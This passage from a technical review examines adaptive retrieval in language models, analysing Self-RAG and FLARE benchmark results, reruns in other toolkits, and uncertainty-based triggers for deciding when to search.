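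Reading the passages separately also means that agreement between them doesn't affect which answer is chosen. If four passages support Delaware and one supports Pennsylvania, Self-RAG still chooses the Pennsylvania sentence if it scores higher than each of the four Delaware sentences. For tasks with fixed options, such as true or false, Asai and colleagues instead added up each option's scores across the passages, which works like a weighted vote.

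Self-RAG takes more computation than plain RAG. With five passages, the model writes five versions of the first sentence and up to ten of each later one, then discards most of them. The versions don't depend on one another, so a system can generate them in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

### The 2023 results

Asai and colleagues trained Self-RAG generators from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Their most informative baseline is a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on the same requests and answers, without reflection tokens or passages, and given retrieved passages only at test time. They also tested ChatGPT and Alpaca, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

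The PopQA and TriviaQA scores measure containment accuracy. In PubHealth, the model judges whether health claims are true. For ASQA, citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany, and citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations.

| Score (%) | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation precision | ASQA citation recall |
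|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 30.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 31.7 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with retrieval | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 31.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Alpaca 7B with retrieval | 46.7 | 64.1 | 40.2 | 30.9 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| ChatGPT alone | 29.3 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 35.3 | – | – |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 40.7 | 65.1 | 76.6 |

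These were strong results for small models in 2023. On PopQA, Self-RAG 7B answered about 87 more of the 1,399 questions correctly than the fine-tuned baseline. It also beat ChatGPT with retrieval on four of the six measures. Retrieval lowered ChatGPT's scores on TriviaQA and PubHealth, and ChatGPT without retrieval had the best TriviaQA score in the table.

The citation scores show the largest gap, but the comparison with the other Llama models overstates Self-RAG's advantage. Self-RAG generates each sentence from one passage, so it can cite that passage automatically. The fine-tuned baseline was trained without passages and had to follow written instructions on how to cite. ChatGPT could follow such instructions, and its citations were almost as precise as Self-RAG 7B's, with better recall.

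Citing well also didn't make Self-RAG's ASQA answers more correct. Alpaca 13B with retrieval scored 34.8% on ASQA correctness, ahead of both versions of Self-RAG, although Asai and colleagues describe Self-RAG as the best on all tasks among models built without private training data.

Self-RAG's headline scores mainly measure how well the model answers once it has the passages, and they provide little evidence of whether it searches selectively. The PopQA test used only entities with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month. Small models rarely know about these, so searching for nearly every question is the right policy. On ASQA, the system always searched. On the other tasks, the low threshold of 0.2 made searching more likely.

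### Which parts made the difference

Asai and colleagues removed parts of Self-RAG one at a time to find out which mattered, using a smaller 7B version trained on 50,000 examples. For ASQA, they used 150 questions.

| Score (%) | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, 50,000 examples | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| *Changes to training* | | | |
| No passages in training | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
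| Top passage always included, no reflection tokens | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| *Changes to answering* | | | |
| Never search | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |
| Search only when the model writes Yes | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Always search, top passage only | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| No IsSup in the score | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

Removing the critic and its reflection tokens hurt most on ASQA, where correctness fell by 14 points. Oddly, the model trained without any passages did much better on ASQA than the model trained without the critic, though the two were only a point apart on PopQA. Perhaps training on the top passage regardless of its quality taught the model without the critic to follow bad passages, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

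Using only the top passage lowered results by 3.7 points on PopQA and 3.5 on ASQA. These drops reflect the combined benefit of having more passages and choosing between them. Removing IsSup from the score lowered results by 1.4 points on PopQA, or about 20 questions, and by 1.5 on ASQA, where the difference is too small to mean much with 150 questions. IsSup, the grade that decides the Biden example, therefore seems to have corrected few answers. It more clearly improved citation accuracy.

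On PubHealth, the model scored 73.0% without searching and 73.5% when it searched, so retrieval explains almost none of Self-RAG's large lead over Alpaca on this task.

When the system searched only if the model wrote Yes, PopQA accuracy was 28.3%, barely above the 24.7% it reached without searching. Using the threshold of 0.2 instead raised accuracy to 45.5%. The model's own decisions therefore gained only 3.6 of the 20.8 points that retrieval could add, on questions where it nearly always needed help. It presumably wrote Yes far too rarely, which is surprising because GPT-4's worked examples called for a search even for the capital of France. One possible reason is that most of the training requests were general instructions, many of which need no search.

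Asai and colleagues also varied the threshold δ on PopQA and PubHealth. Raising it sharply reduced the number of searches on both. Accuracy fell considerably on PopQA and less on PubHealth, which fits the small contribution of retrieval there. A threshold like this is useful for reducing searches on tasks that don't depend on retrieval. But none of these tests compared the full system with an otherwise identical one that always searched, so they don't show whether skipping a search ever improved the answers.

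### How reliable are the grades?

Self-RAG's scoring works only if the model grades passages and sentences correctly. Asai and colleagues had people check 50 outputs sampled from PopQA and from a task of writing short biographies.

| Human check (%) | PopQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plausible and supported by the passage | 92.5 | 70.0 |
| IsRel grade correct | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| IsSup grade correct | 90.0 | 85.0 |

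The top row leaves out answers that Self-RAG itself had marked as unsupported or based on an irrelevant passage, so it overstates the share of all answers that were supported. The sample is also small, and a rate of 90% on 50 outputs is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%.

In one published example, the model correctly graded its own sentence as contradicting the retrieved passage. It had written that the banker Rory Tapner had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010, but according to the passage he stepped down in 2015. A system with a strict rule against unsupported sentences would have removed the claim.

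In another example, the question was who wrote *The Lie*. The retriever found a passage about *Lying*, a book by Sam Harris. The model named Harris as the author and graded the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported. Both grades were wrong. Mallen and colleagues blamed this kind of passage for most of the harm retrieval does.

The model can also leave sentences ungraded after it chooses Continue. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, it wrote one sentence that the passage supported, then chose Continue twice and added that he was born in Moscow and was president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. Neither claim is in the passage, though it does mention that he once presided over the jury of the Moscow film festival. In the published output, only the first sentence has an IsSup grade.

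### Less reliance on memory

Training on passages also changed where Self-RAG's answers came from. Asai and colleagues checked whether each model's correct answers to PopQA and TriviaQA questions appeared in the retrieved passages. Only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers were missing from the passages, compared with 15–20% for Alpaca and Llama 2 chat models.

This is desirable in a system that cites its sources, but it has both benefits and drawbacks for adaptive retrieval, because skipping a search helps only if the model can answer from knowledge stored in its parameters.

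A later rerun suggests that this can be a serious problem. In *RAGLAB*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the Self-RAG data. They ran the competing methods, including FLARE, on versions trained on the same data with the special tokens removed. All methods used the same retriever and 500 questions per dataset. Each cell gives the 8B score first and the 70B score second.

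| Score (%), 8B / 70B | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | ASQA correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no search | 25.6 / 25.6 | 68.0 / 76.4 | 20.6 / 27.8 | 25.4 / 32.0 |
| Ordinary model, plain RAG | 38.8 / 39.6 | 64.8 / 73.6 | 28.2 / 33.8 | 23.8 / 27.6 |
| Ordinary model, FLARE | 34.6 / 37.0 | 64.2 / 73.6 | 28.8 / 33.2 | 23.5 / 26.0 |
| Self-RAG, never search | 14.8 / 30.0 | 31.4 / 76.6 | 11.2 / 30.8 | 7.6 / 30.0 |
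| Self-RAG, adaptive | 35.6 / 48.8 | 56.4 / 77.4 | 21.0 / 40.6 | 23.6 / 39.8 |
| Self-RAG, always search | 38.0 / 45.2 | 61.8 / 77.6 | 23.0 / 40.6 | 32.3 / 46.0 |

At 8B parameters, Self-RAG beat plain RAG only on ASQA, and only when it always searched. Adaptive retrieval made it less accurate on all four datasets, probably because the model did so badly on its own. Without searching, it answered 31.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model trained on the same data, so every skipped search carried a large risk of a wrong answer.

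The 70B model did about as well as the ordinary one without searching, and it beat plain RAG on all four datasets. Its lead on HotpotQA's two-article questions suggests that reading one passage at a time doesn't prevent it from doing well there. On PopQA, it scored 3.6 points higher with adaptive retrieval than when it always searched, a difference of 18 questions. That is some evidence that selective searching can help, although on ASQA it lowered the score by 6 points.

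Part of the 70B model's lead may come from the scoring. When it always searched, its accuracy on HotpotQA was higher than plain RAG's, but its F1 was 26.0, compared with 44.0 for plain RAG. F1 penalises extra words, so Self-RAG was probably writing longer answers, which are more likely to contain the reference answer.

The contrast between the two sizes is also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues trained them differently. They updated all the weights of the 8B model but used QLoRA for the 70B model, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The larger model may have kept its parametric knowledge because of its size or because its training updated fewer weights.

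## Do the triggers fire at the right moments?

Researchers also test triggers separately, because final accuracy doesn't show whether they fire at the right moments. In these tests, Self-RAG's decisions were close to chance and FLARE's were only slightly better.

### Scoring a trigger as a classifier

To test a trigger, researchers first have the model answer every question without retrieval. They mark each answer right or wrong, then compute the trigger's uncertainty score for each question. The test measures self-knowledge, or how well these scores distinguish the questions the model can answer alone from those it can't.

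The usual measure is ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen question it got right. A perfect trigger scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the questions the model got right tend to have the higher uncertainty scores. For example, suppose three wrongly answered questions have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two correctly answered ones have 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each wrongly answered question with each correctly answered one gives six pairs. The wrongly answered question has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

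The AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so a trigger with a high AUC can still search for every question if its threshold is badly set. The labels also count a question as needing a search if the model gets it wrong, even if no search would find the answer. FLARE decides whether to search sentence by sentence, but the label covers the whole answer, so the test could miss some of FLARE's ability to pick the right moment within a long answer.

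### Self-RAG on questions that need a search

Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024) built *RetrievalQA*, a set of questions that all call for retrieval. They started with 9,336 questions, mostly about recent news and obscure facts, and kept the 1,271 for which GPT-4's unaided answer shared no words with the reference answer. They then ran Self-RAG 7B at several thresholds.

| Self-RAG 7B | Questions it searched for | Correct answers |
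|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.25 | 100% | 31.9% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 23.0% | 10.6% |
| Threshold 0.75 | 0% | 6.0% |
| No threshold, search when the model writes the token | 0.4% | 6.0% |

A moderate change in the threshold switched Self-RAG from searching for every question to searching for none. In the last row, the model preferred Yes to No for 23% of the questions but wrote the retrieval token for only 0.4%. Presumably some other token, such as the first word of an answer, was usually more probable than Yes or No. That would also explain why PopQA accuracy was so low when Asai and colleagues let the model decide by writing Yes.

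These questions can't test whether Self-RAG distinguishes questions that need a search from those that don't, because a rule that always searched would score 100%. Zhang, Fang and Chen added 1,514 questions that GPT-2, a far older model with 124 million parameters, could answer without searching. The two groups should be easy to separate, since GPT-4 fails on the first and GPT-2 succeeds on the second. But at a threshold of 0.5, the published figures imply that Self-RAG searched for 23% of the hard questions and about 20% of the easy ones. Its decisions were right for 53.6% of the combined set, slightly below the 54.4% it would have scored by never searching.

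Simply asking a model whether it needed to search worked better for the strongest models of the time. GPT-4 decided correctly for 76.0% of a 500-question sample and GPT-3.5 for 61.3% of the full set, compared with 44.3% for Llama 2 7B. Adding the current date and four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 67.1%. So at least part of the information needed for a better decision was already available in some models, though these models are now several generations old.

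### FLARE against simple uncertainty scores

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the broadest test of triggers, comparing 35 methods using Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Four of the datasets were described earlier. The other two are SQuAD, which has questions about individual Wikipedia paragraphs, and MuSiQue, which has multi-step questions. They didn't test Self-RAG.

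Eight of the methods were published retrieval systems, including FLARE. The other 27 were general measures of uncertainty, most of them developed for other purposes. With these, the model answers once without retrieval, and a small classifier uses the uncertainty score to decide whether to search and answer again. One of the simplest is mean entropy. The entropy of a token's probability distribution is

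$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Mean entropy averages this over the answer, while max entropy takes the highest value. Lexical similarity works differently: it samples several answers and measures how alike they are.

| AUC | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
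|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Max entropy | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

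FLARE was never far above chance, and mean entropy beat it on all six datasets even though both use the model's token probabilities. The gap may have more to do with the text being scored than with FLARE's reliance on a single improbable token, since max entropy also depends on one token and did about as well as mean entropy. With FLARE's original prompts, the model writes out its reasoning, which contains many words unrelated to the fact in question, whereas the uncertainty measures used a simpler question-answering prompt.

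Better self-knowledge didn't always bring better answers. The next table shows containment accuracy and the average number of model calls and searches per question.

| | Natural Questions | Model calls | Searches | 2Wiki | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 31.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 37.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 45.0% | 3.1 | 2.1 | 42.4% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
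| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 45.6% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| SeaKR | 40.6% | 14.6 | 1.0 | 39.8% | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 45.4% | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Mean entropy | 49.8% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 37.8% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Lexical similarity | 51.2% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 37.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

On Natural Questions, FLARE made about two searches per question and got two more questions right than the model did alone. The standard deviation of these scores is about two percentage points, or 10 questions, so the gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Tuning FLARE on Natural Questions data raised its score to 46.2%, still below the score from a single search at the start.

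The simple scores matched or beat the complex systems on Natural Questions and SQuAD. On TriviaQA, where always searching lowered the score, mean entropy triggered a search for 30% of the questions and reached 65.0%, 1.4 points more than never searching. DRAGIN did slightly better at 66.6%, but it took about three times as many model calls.

Parts of this comparison favor the simple scores. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier for each uncertainty measure and reported the best, while the published systems mostly ran with their original settings. The 1.6 model calls per question reported for lexical similarity also can't include the extra answers that method samples, because one initial answer plus a second for the 58% of questions that triggered a search already adds up to 1.6. Even so, computing all 27 uncertainty measures took less than an hour on one A100 GPU, compared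 with about 6 hours for SeaKR and 18 each for FLARE and DRAGIN.

The classifiers built on the simple scores also weren't very selective. They searched for at least 90% of the questions in SQuAD and the three multi-step datasets, so their accuracy there was almost the same as with always searching. FLARE, DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG all did better than that on 2Wiki, but good timing is unlikely to be the reason. DRAGIN's AUC on 2Wiki was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. IRCoT, which has no uncertainty trigger and searches after each sentence of reasoning, scored 45.4%, almost the same as DRAGIN. Like IRCoT, all three systems can search more than once, which lets them look up the second fact after finding the first.

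Across methods and datasets, the correlation between AUC and answer accuracy was −0.02. A system could therefore show a large gain in accuracy even if its trigger performed no better than chance.

### Self-RAG and FLARE in one toolkit

*FlashRAG* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests 16 RAG methods, including Self-RAG and FLARE, in one software toolkit. The methods all use the same Wikipedia passages, and most use the same embedding retriever. The scores below are exact match for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions (another set of questions about single facts), and F1 for the other datasets.

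| | Base model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Llama 3 8B | 22.6 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 28.4 | 33.9 | 21.7 |
| Plain RAG | Llama 3 8B | 35.1 | 58.8 | 15.7 | 35.3 | 21.0 | 36.7 |
| FLARE | Llama 3 8B | 22.5 | 55.8 | 20.2 | 28.0 | 33.9 | 20.7 |
| Self-RAG | Llama 2 7B | 36.4 | 38.2 | 21.9 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 32.7 |

FLARE scored nearly the same as no retrieval on five of the six datasets, most likely because it rarely searched. The prompt told the model to give only the answer, so a draft was often just a few tokens long, with few chances for a token's probability to fall below the threshold that triggers a search. The paper doesn't state that threshold. On 2Wiki, not searching was better, since plain RAG scored almost 13 points lower than no retrieval. Jin and colleagues write that FLARE improved substantially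 on plain RAG for HotpotQA, but their table shows it scoring 7 points lower.

We can't compare Self-RAG directly with the other rows because it ran on an older base model. Exact match also penalises extra words, and Self-RAG could write up to 100 tokens while the others were limited to 32. That may account for much of its poor TriviaQA score, since Asai and colleagues reported 66.4% for the 7B model when they counted any output that contained the correct answer. Zhang, Song and colleagues' rerun of Self-RAG on Llama 3 is a fairer comparison, and the 8B version also did worse than plain RAG there on three of four datasets.

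Wang, Wei and Ling (2026) found the opposite when they compared FLARE with their own trigger in *Retrieval as a Decision*. They allowed at most one search per question and set FLARE's threshold at 0.5, well below the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues used for most datasets. FLARE still searched for 98–100% of the questions in Natural Questions, with both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. So the same rule can trigger a search almost always or almost never, depending on the prompt, the length of the draft and the threshold.

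### Why token probabilities mislead

As the "devoted" and "dedicated" example showed, a low probability can reflect a choice of words instead of a missing fact. Suppose a model is asked which university Joe Biden attended and samples five answers: "Delaware", "University of Delaware", "the University of Delaware", "U. of Delaware" and "Syracuse". These are five different strings, so their entropy is $\ln 5\approx1.61$, the maximum for five samples. They have only two meanings, with shares of 80% and 20%, so the entropy over meanings is 0.50.

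Semantic entropy, one of the measures in the test by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, groups sampled answers by meaning. Another measure, SAR, keeps the original tokens but gives more weight to those whose removal would change the meaning. SAR's AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, about the same as mean entropy's. Correcting for wording therefore seems to add little when the answers are short. It could matter more for the long sentences that FLARE checks, but this experiment didn't test that.

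Confident errors are harder to correct for. Once a model has made a mistake, its later probabilities are conditioned on it. If it names the wrong founder of Versus, it may then describe that person's death correctly, with high probability on every word. Unless the trigger fires on the model's uncertainty about the name, it will probably miss the error.

FLARE missed more errors on some multi-step questions. According to figures from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, it wrongly treated the model as knowing the answer for 20% of questions in Natural Questions and 53% in HotpotQA. This is partly because the model alone was wrong more often on HotpotQA. But FLARE also missed a larger share of the model's wrong answers there, about three quarters compared with just over a third on Natural Questions.

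Training a model to follow instructions adds another complication by changing its token probabilities. Wang and colleagues argue that this training concentrates so much probability on one token that entropy loses most of its range. With only two possible tokens, entropy is 0.056 when the likelier one has a probability of 0.99 and 0.001 when it has a probability of 0.9999. Both values are close to zero, although the less likely token is 100 times as probable in the first case.

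I expect this to make thresholds harder to set, but not to make entropy useless, because squeezing the scores together doesn't change their order.

The evidence on this point is mixed too. Mean entropy had an AUC of 0.62–0.74 on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. At the same entropy threshold of 0.80, the trigger that Wang and colleagues tested searched for 2.8% of TriviaQA questions with Qwen and 52.4% with Llama. They describe Llama as the sharper model, but if its entropies were lower, the trigger should have searched less often with it.

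### Triggers that follow the uncertainty through the answer

DRAGIN, by Su and colleagues, keeps FLARE's approach but ignores stopwords such as "the" and considers how important each uncertain token is to the text. It builds its query from the words the model attends to most. Its accuracy was among the best in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, but its AUC was 0.46–0.58, so there is little reason to credit the trigger for that accuracy.

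Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, argue that triggers like these often react too late, after the model has already written something false. Their method, ETC, looks for sudden changes in entropy instead of high values. For three consecutive tokens, it computes the second difference:

$$\Delta^2H_i=H_{i+2}-2H_{i+1}+H_i.$$

If the entropies are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, the second difference is 1.0, because the rise grows from 0.1 to 1.1. ETC averages each second difference with the previous one, giving less weight to whichever is further from the running mean, and searches if the size of the result reaches a threshold. One weakness is that ETC wouldn't search if a model were equally unsure at every token, because the second difference would be zero.

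| Llama 3 8B | 2Wiki (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | StrategyQA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 25.8 | 37.9 | 66.7 |
| One search | 34.9 | 45.4 | 65.1 |
| FLARE | 27.6 | 34.1 | 60.9 |
| DRAGIN | 30.2 | 37.8 | 66.2 |
| ETC | 45.3 | 48.7 | 67.2 |

ETC also searched less, averaging 1.29 searches per question across four datasets and three models, against 3.31 for DRAGIN. Since Li and colleagues wrote queries the way DRAGIN does, the gain over DRAGIN is fairly good evidence that timing can matter. It is weaker evidence that the second difference helps, because in a test on Llama 2 7B, a version using only the change from one token to the next averaged 34.1, compared with 34.4 for the full method and 30.7 for DRAGIN.

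Three people also checked 100 examples from 2Wiki by hand. The model had written incorrect tokens before the search in 33% of cases with DRAGIN and 22% with ETC. They classed 95% of DRAGIN's searches and 79% of ETC's as redundant. Li and colleagues define a redundant search as one for a question the model could have answered correctly without it, but none of their models got 20% of 2Wiki questions exactly right without retrieval. These percentages make more sense as the share of searches that didn't improve the answer, which is how the paper counts redundancy elsewhere.

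### Triggers that look inside the model or at the question

SeaKR measures uncertainty from the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. When uncertainty exceeds a threshold, it searches and keeps the passage that reduces uncertainty most. In the tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, it had the highest AUC in the table above for all three single-fact datasets, reaching 0.78 on TriviaQA. But with the threshold from its original paper, it searched for every question in those datasets, so its good ranking didn't prevent any unnecessary searches. On 2Wiki its AUC was only 0.37, which suggests that activations are a less reliable signal for questions that take several steps.

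Adaptive-RAG's classifier uses only the question as input and doesn't take the answering model's uncertainty into account. To make its training labels, the developers tried no search, one search and repeated searches on each question, then labeled the question with the simplest option that gave the right answer. When none did, they based the label on the dataset the question came from, assuming that questions from multi-step datasets need repeated searches.

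This approach did best on the multi-step datasets, with an AUC of 0.71 on 2Wiki, but scored only 0.49 on TriviaQA. That pattern is plausible for a classifier that reads only the question, because the wording often shows that a question has two steps but is much less useful for predicting whether a particular model remembers a particular fact.

### TARG and the limits of uncertainty

TARG, the method of Wang and colleagues, makes one decision per question. The model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer without retrieval, and the system compares the two most probable tokens at each step. Their margin, $g_t$, is the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The uncertainty score is

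$$U=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20}e^{-g_t/3}.$$

Because $e^{g_t}$ equals the ratio of the two probabilities, each term is the cube root of the ratio of the second-highest token probability to the highest, and it equals 1 when they are tied. In the two-token example above, the term is 0.22 when the higher probability is 0.99 and 0.05 when it is 0.9999, so the margin separates cases whose entropies are both near zero. When Wang and colleagues sorted questions into ten groups by this score, the model's unaided accuracy fell fairly steadily from the most confident group to the least.

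Not all of TARG's reported gains come from retrieval. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, exact match was 80.8% without retrieval and 83.8% with TARG, which searched for only 0.1% of the questions. Those searches can add at most 0.1 points, so nearly all of the 3-point gain must come from some other difference between the two runs.

TARG's threshold also transfers badly between datasets. When Wang and colleagues applied the best threshold for Natural Questions to TriviaQA, Llama's exact match was 68.2%, close to the 66.8% it got by always searching. Retuning the threshold raised it to 83.6%. At one threshold on Natural Questions, checking the score repeatedly during the answer, as FLARE does, raised the share of questions with a search from 6.2% to 88.2%, while exact match stayed at about 39%.

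The paper's most useful result shows how retrieval affects answers to the questions the trigger selects. Wang and colleagues compared each question's answers with and without retrieval and counted how often retrieval changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

| Share of all questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, and the search corrected the answer | 5.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
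| Uncertain, and the search spoiled the answer | 10.2% | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| Confident, but a search would have corrected the answer | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The trigger missed few questions that a search would have fixed. But among the questions it marked as uncertain, searching did more harm than good on all three datasets. With Qwen, searching did more good than harm only on Natural Questions. An unsure model may still be right, and a poor passage may sway it more easily. In these cases, a more accurate measure of uncertainty would help only if it also identified the questions for which the retrieved passages would lead to a better answer than the model's own guess.

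## What do these methods assume about the use of passages?

FLARE assumes that when the model has low confidence in a sentence, rewriting it with retrieved documents will improve it. Self-RAG assumes less, because it is trained to use passages and grades what it writes from them. But neither method compares its answer with retrieval to the answer it would have given without it.

### When a search is worth making

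For accuracy alone, a system should search if the model is more likely to be right with the retrieved passages than without them. Wang and colleagues write the difference for a question $q$ as

$$\Delta(q)=A^{(1)}(q)-A^{(0)}(q),$$

where $A^{(1)}$ is the chance of a correct answer with passages and $A^{(0)}$ is the chance without them. The system should search when $\Delta(q)$ is positive. Uncertainty triggers estimate only $A^{(0)}$. The invented examples below show where that leads if a trigger searches whenever the chance alone is below 0.8.

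| Question about | Chance alone | Chance with passages | Is a search worthwhile? | Does the trigger search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous fact | 0.95 | 0.90 | No | No |
| An obscure fact that the collection covers | 0.10 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| An obscure fact missing from the collection | 0.10 | 0.08 | No | Yes |
| A half-remembered fact about someone with a famous namesake | 0.60 | 0.35 | No | Yes |

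Uncertainty is still a reasonable stand-in for the gain from searching. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared answers written with no passage and with one passage. They paired each question whose answer the passage corrected with each one whose answer it spoiled. In 63–74% of the pairs, depending on the model, dataset and retriever, the model had been less confident about the question whose answer was corrected. Confident answers are usually right, so a passage can correct few of them and may spoil some. This test leaves out questions that the model gets wrong both with and without the passage, like most of those in the table's third row.

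According to Wang and colleagues, an uncertainty threshold works only if searching helps on average when uncertainty is above it and doesn't help on average when uncertainty is below it. They call this condition usefulness calibration. They note that it depends on the retriever and the document collection, and that some sets of questions may have no such threshold.

### FLARE tests the draft but not the rewrite

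Jiang and colleagues started from the idea that a model should search only when it lacks the knowledge it needs. FLARE's algorithm also treats missing knowledge as a sufficient reason to search, because it replaces the draft sentence with the rewritten one without a second test.

Suppose the draft correctly says that Joe Biden attended the University of Delaware, but "Delaware" has a probability of only 0.7. With the threshold θ at 0.8, FLARE searches. If the documents are about his professorship at the University of Pennsylvania, the rewritten sentence may name Pennsylvania instead, and FLARE will keep it even if "Pennsylvania" has a probability of 0.5. The error can also spread to later sentences, because the model drafts them from an answer that now contains it.

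FLARE could have included a second test like the one in Varshney and colleagues' earlier system, which kept reading passages until the model reached a confident answer. But this test would miss some errors, because a misleading passage can lead a model to assign a high probability to a wrong answer. For example, GPT-3 may well have been confident when it named Noel Black as the director of *Black*.

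The same gap appears in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026). The model first answers a multiple-choice biomedical question without retrieval. If its top two options are too close in probability, the system adds five documents to the prompt and the model answers again. The system returns the second answer without comparing it with the first, although it already has the first answer and its probabilities.

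### Self-RAG checks its answers, but only those written from passages

Asai and colleagues argued that retrieval doesn't guarantee answers consistent with the passages, because ordinary models aren't explicitly trained to follow them. Self-RAG's training is meant to fix this. The demonstration they published with their code shows the training working. Given a question about llamas and alpacas and a passage on the subject, the model repeats the relevant sentence almost word for word and grades it as fully supported.

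The Retrieve token is also closer to the correct rule than FLARE's trigger. GPT-4 assigned its labels by judging whether documents would help, which concerns $\Delta$, though not for this particular generator. The value No covers both text that needs no facts and text that retrieval may not improve.

After a search, Self-RAG uses IsRel and IsSup to check whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the generated sentence. FLARE has no such check. However, the same model writes and grades the sentence, so if it misreads the passage, both the sentence and the grade can be wrong. This happened when Self-RAG credited *The Lie* to Sam Harris.

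Once Self-RAG decides to search, it also cannot fall back on a sentence written without a passage. In the published algorithm, if the Retrieve token is Yes, the model writes every candidate sentence from a prompt containing a passage, and the system ranks only those candidates.

A candidate can still draw on parametric knowledge if the model marks its passage as irrelevant and ignores it, but the scoring puts such candidates at a disadvantage. In this invented example, the candidate written from memory is correct, and the other repeats a fact about a namesake.

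| | Correct, from memory | Wrong, from a namesake's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| IsRel score | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| IsSup score | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| IsUse score, times 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | **1.40** | **2.55** |

This may be one reason why only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages.

LlamaIndex, a software library for building retrieval systems, includes a simplified version of Asai and colleagues' method. This version has no fallback either. It first runs the model on the question alone. If the output contains the retrieval token, it generates one answer per passage and replaces the first output with the highest-scoring answer. If the retriever returns no passages, the program stops with an error.

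Keeping the first output wouldn't always solve this. In Asai and colleagues' demonstration, the model generated only "Sure!" before triggering a search. For a real fallback, the model would need to produce a complete answer with retrieval turned off, which would take some extra computation.

### How much a trigger can gain

A short calculation can separate the trigger's contribution from that of the passages. Let $k$ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without retrieval (the "known" questions). The rescue rate, $r$, is the share of unknown questions that it gets right with retrieval. The harm rate, $h$, is the share of known questions that it gets wrong with retrieval. Suppose the trigger searches for a share $a$ of the unknown questions and a share $b$ of the known ones.

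The model keeps all its known answers except the share $bh$ that a search spoils. It gains the share $ar$ of the unknown ones. Its accuracy is therefore

$$\text{accuracy}=k(1-bh)+(1-k)\,ar.$$

Never searching ($a=b=0$) gives $k$, and always searching ($a=b=1$) gives $k(1-h)+(1-k)r$. A perfect trigger ($a=1$, $b=0$) gives $k+(1-k)r$. The table uses invented values of $k=0.5$ and $h=0.2$. Its imperfect trigger searches for 70% of the unknown questions and 30% of the known ones.

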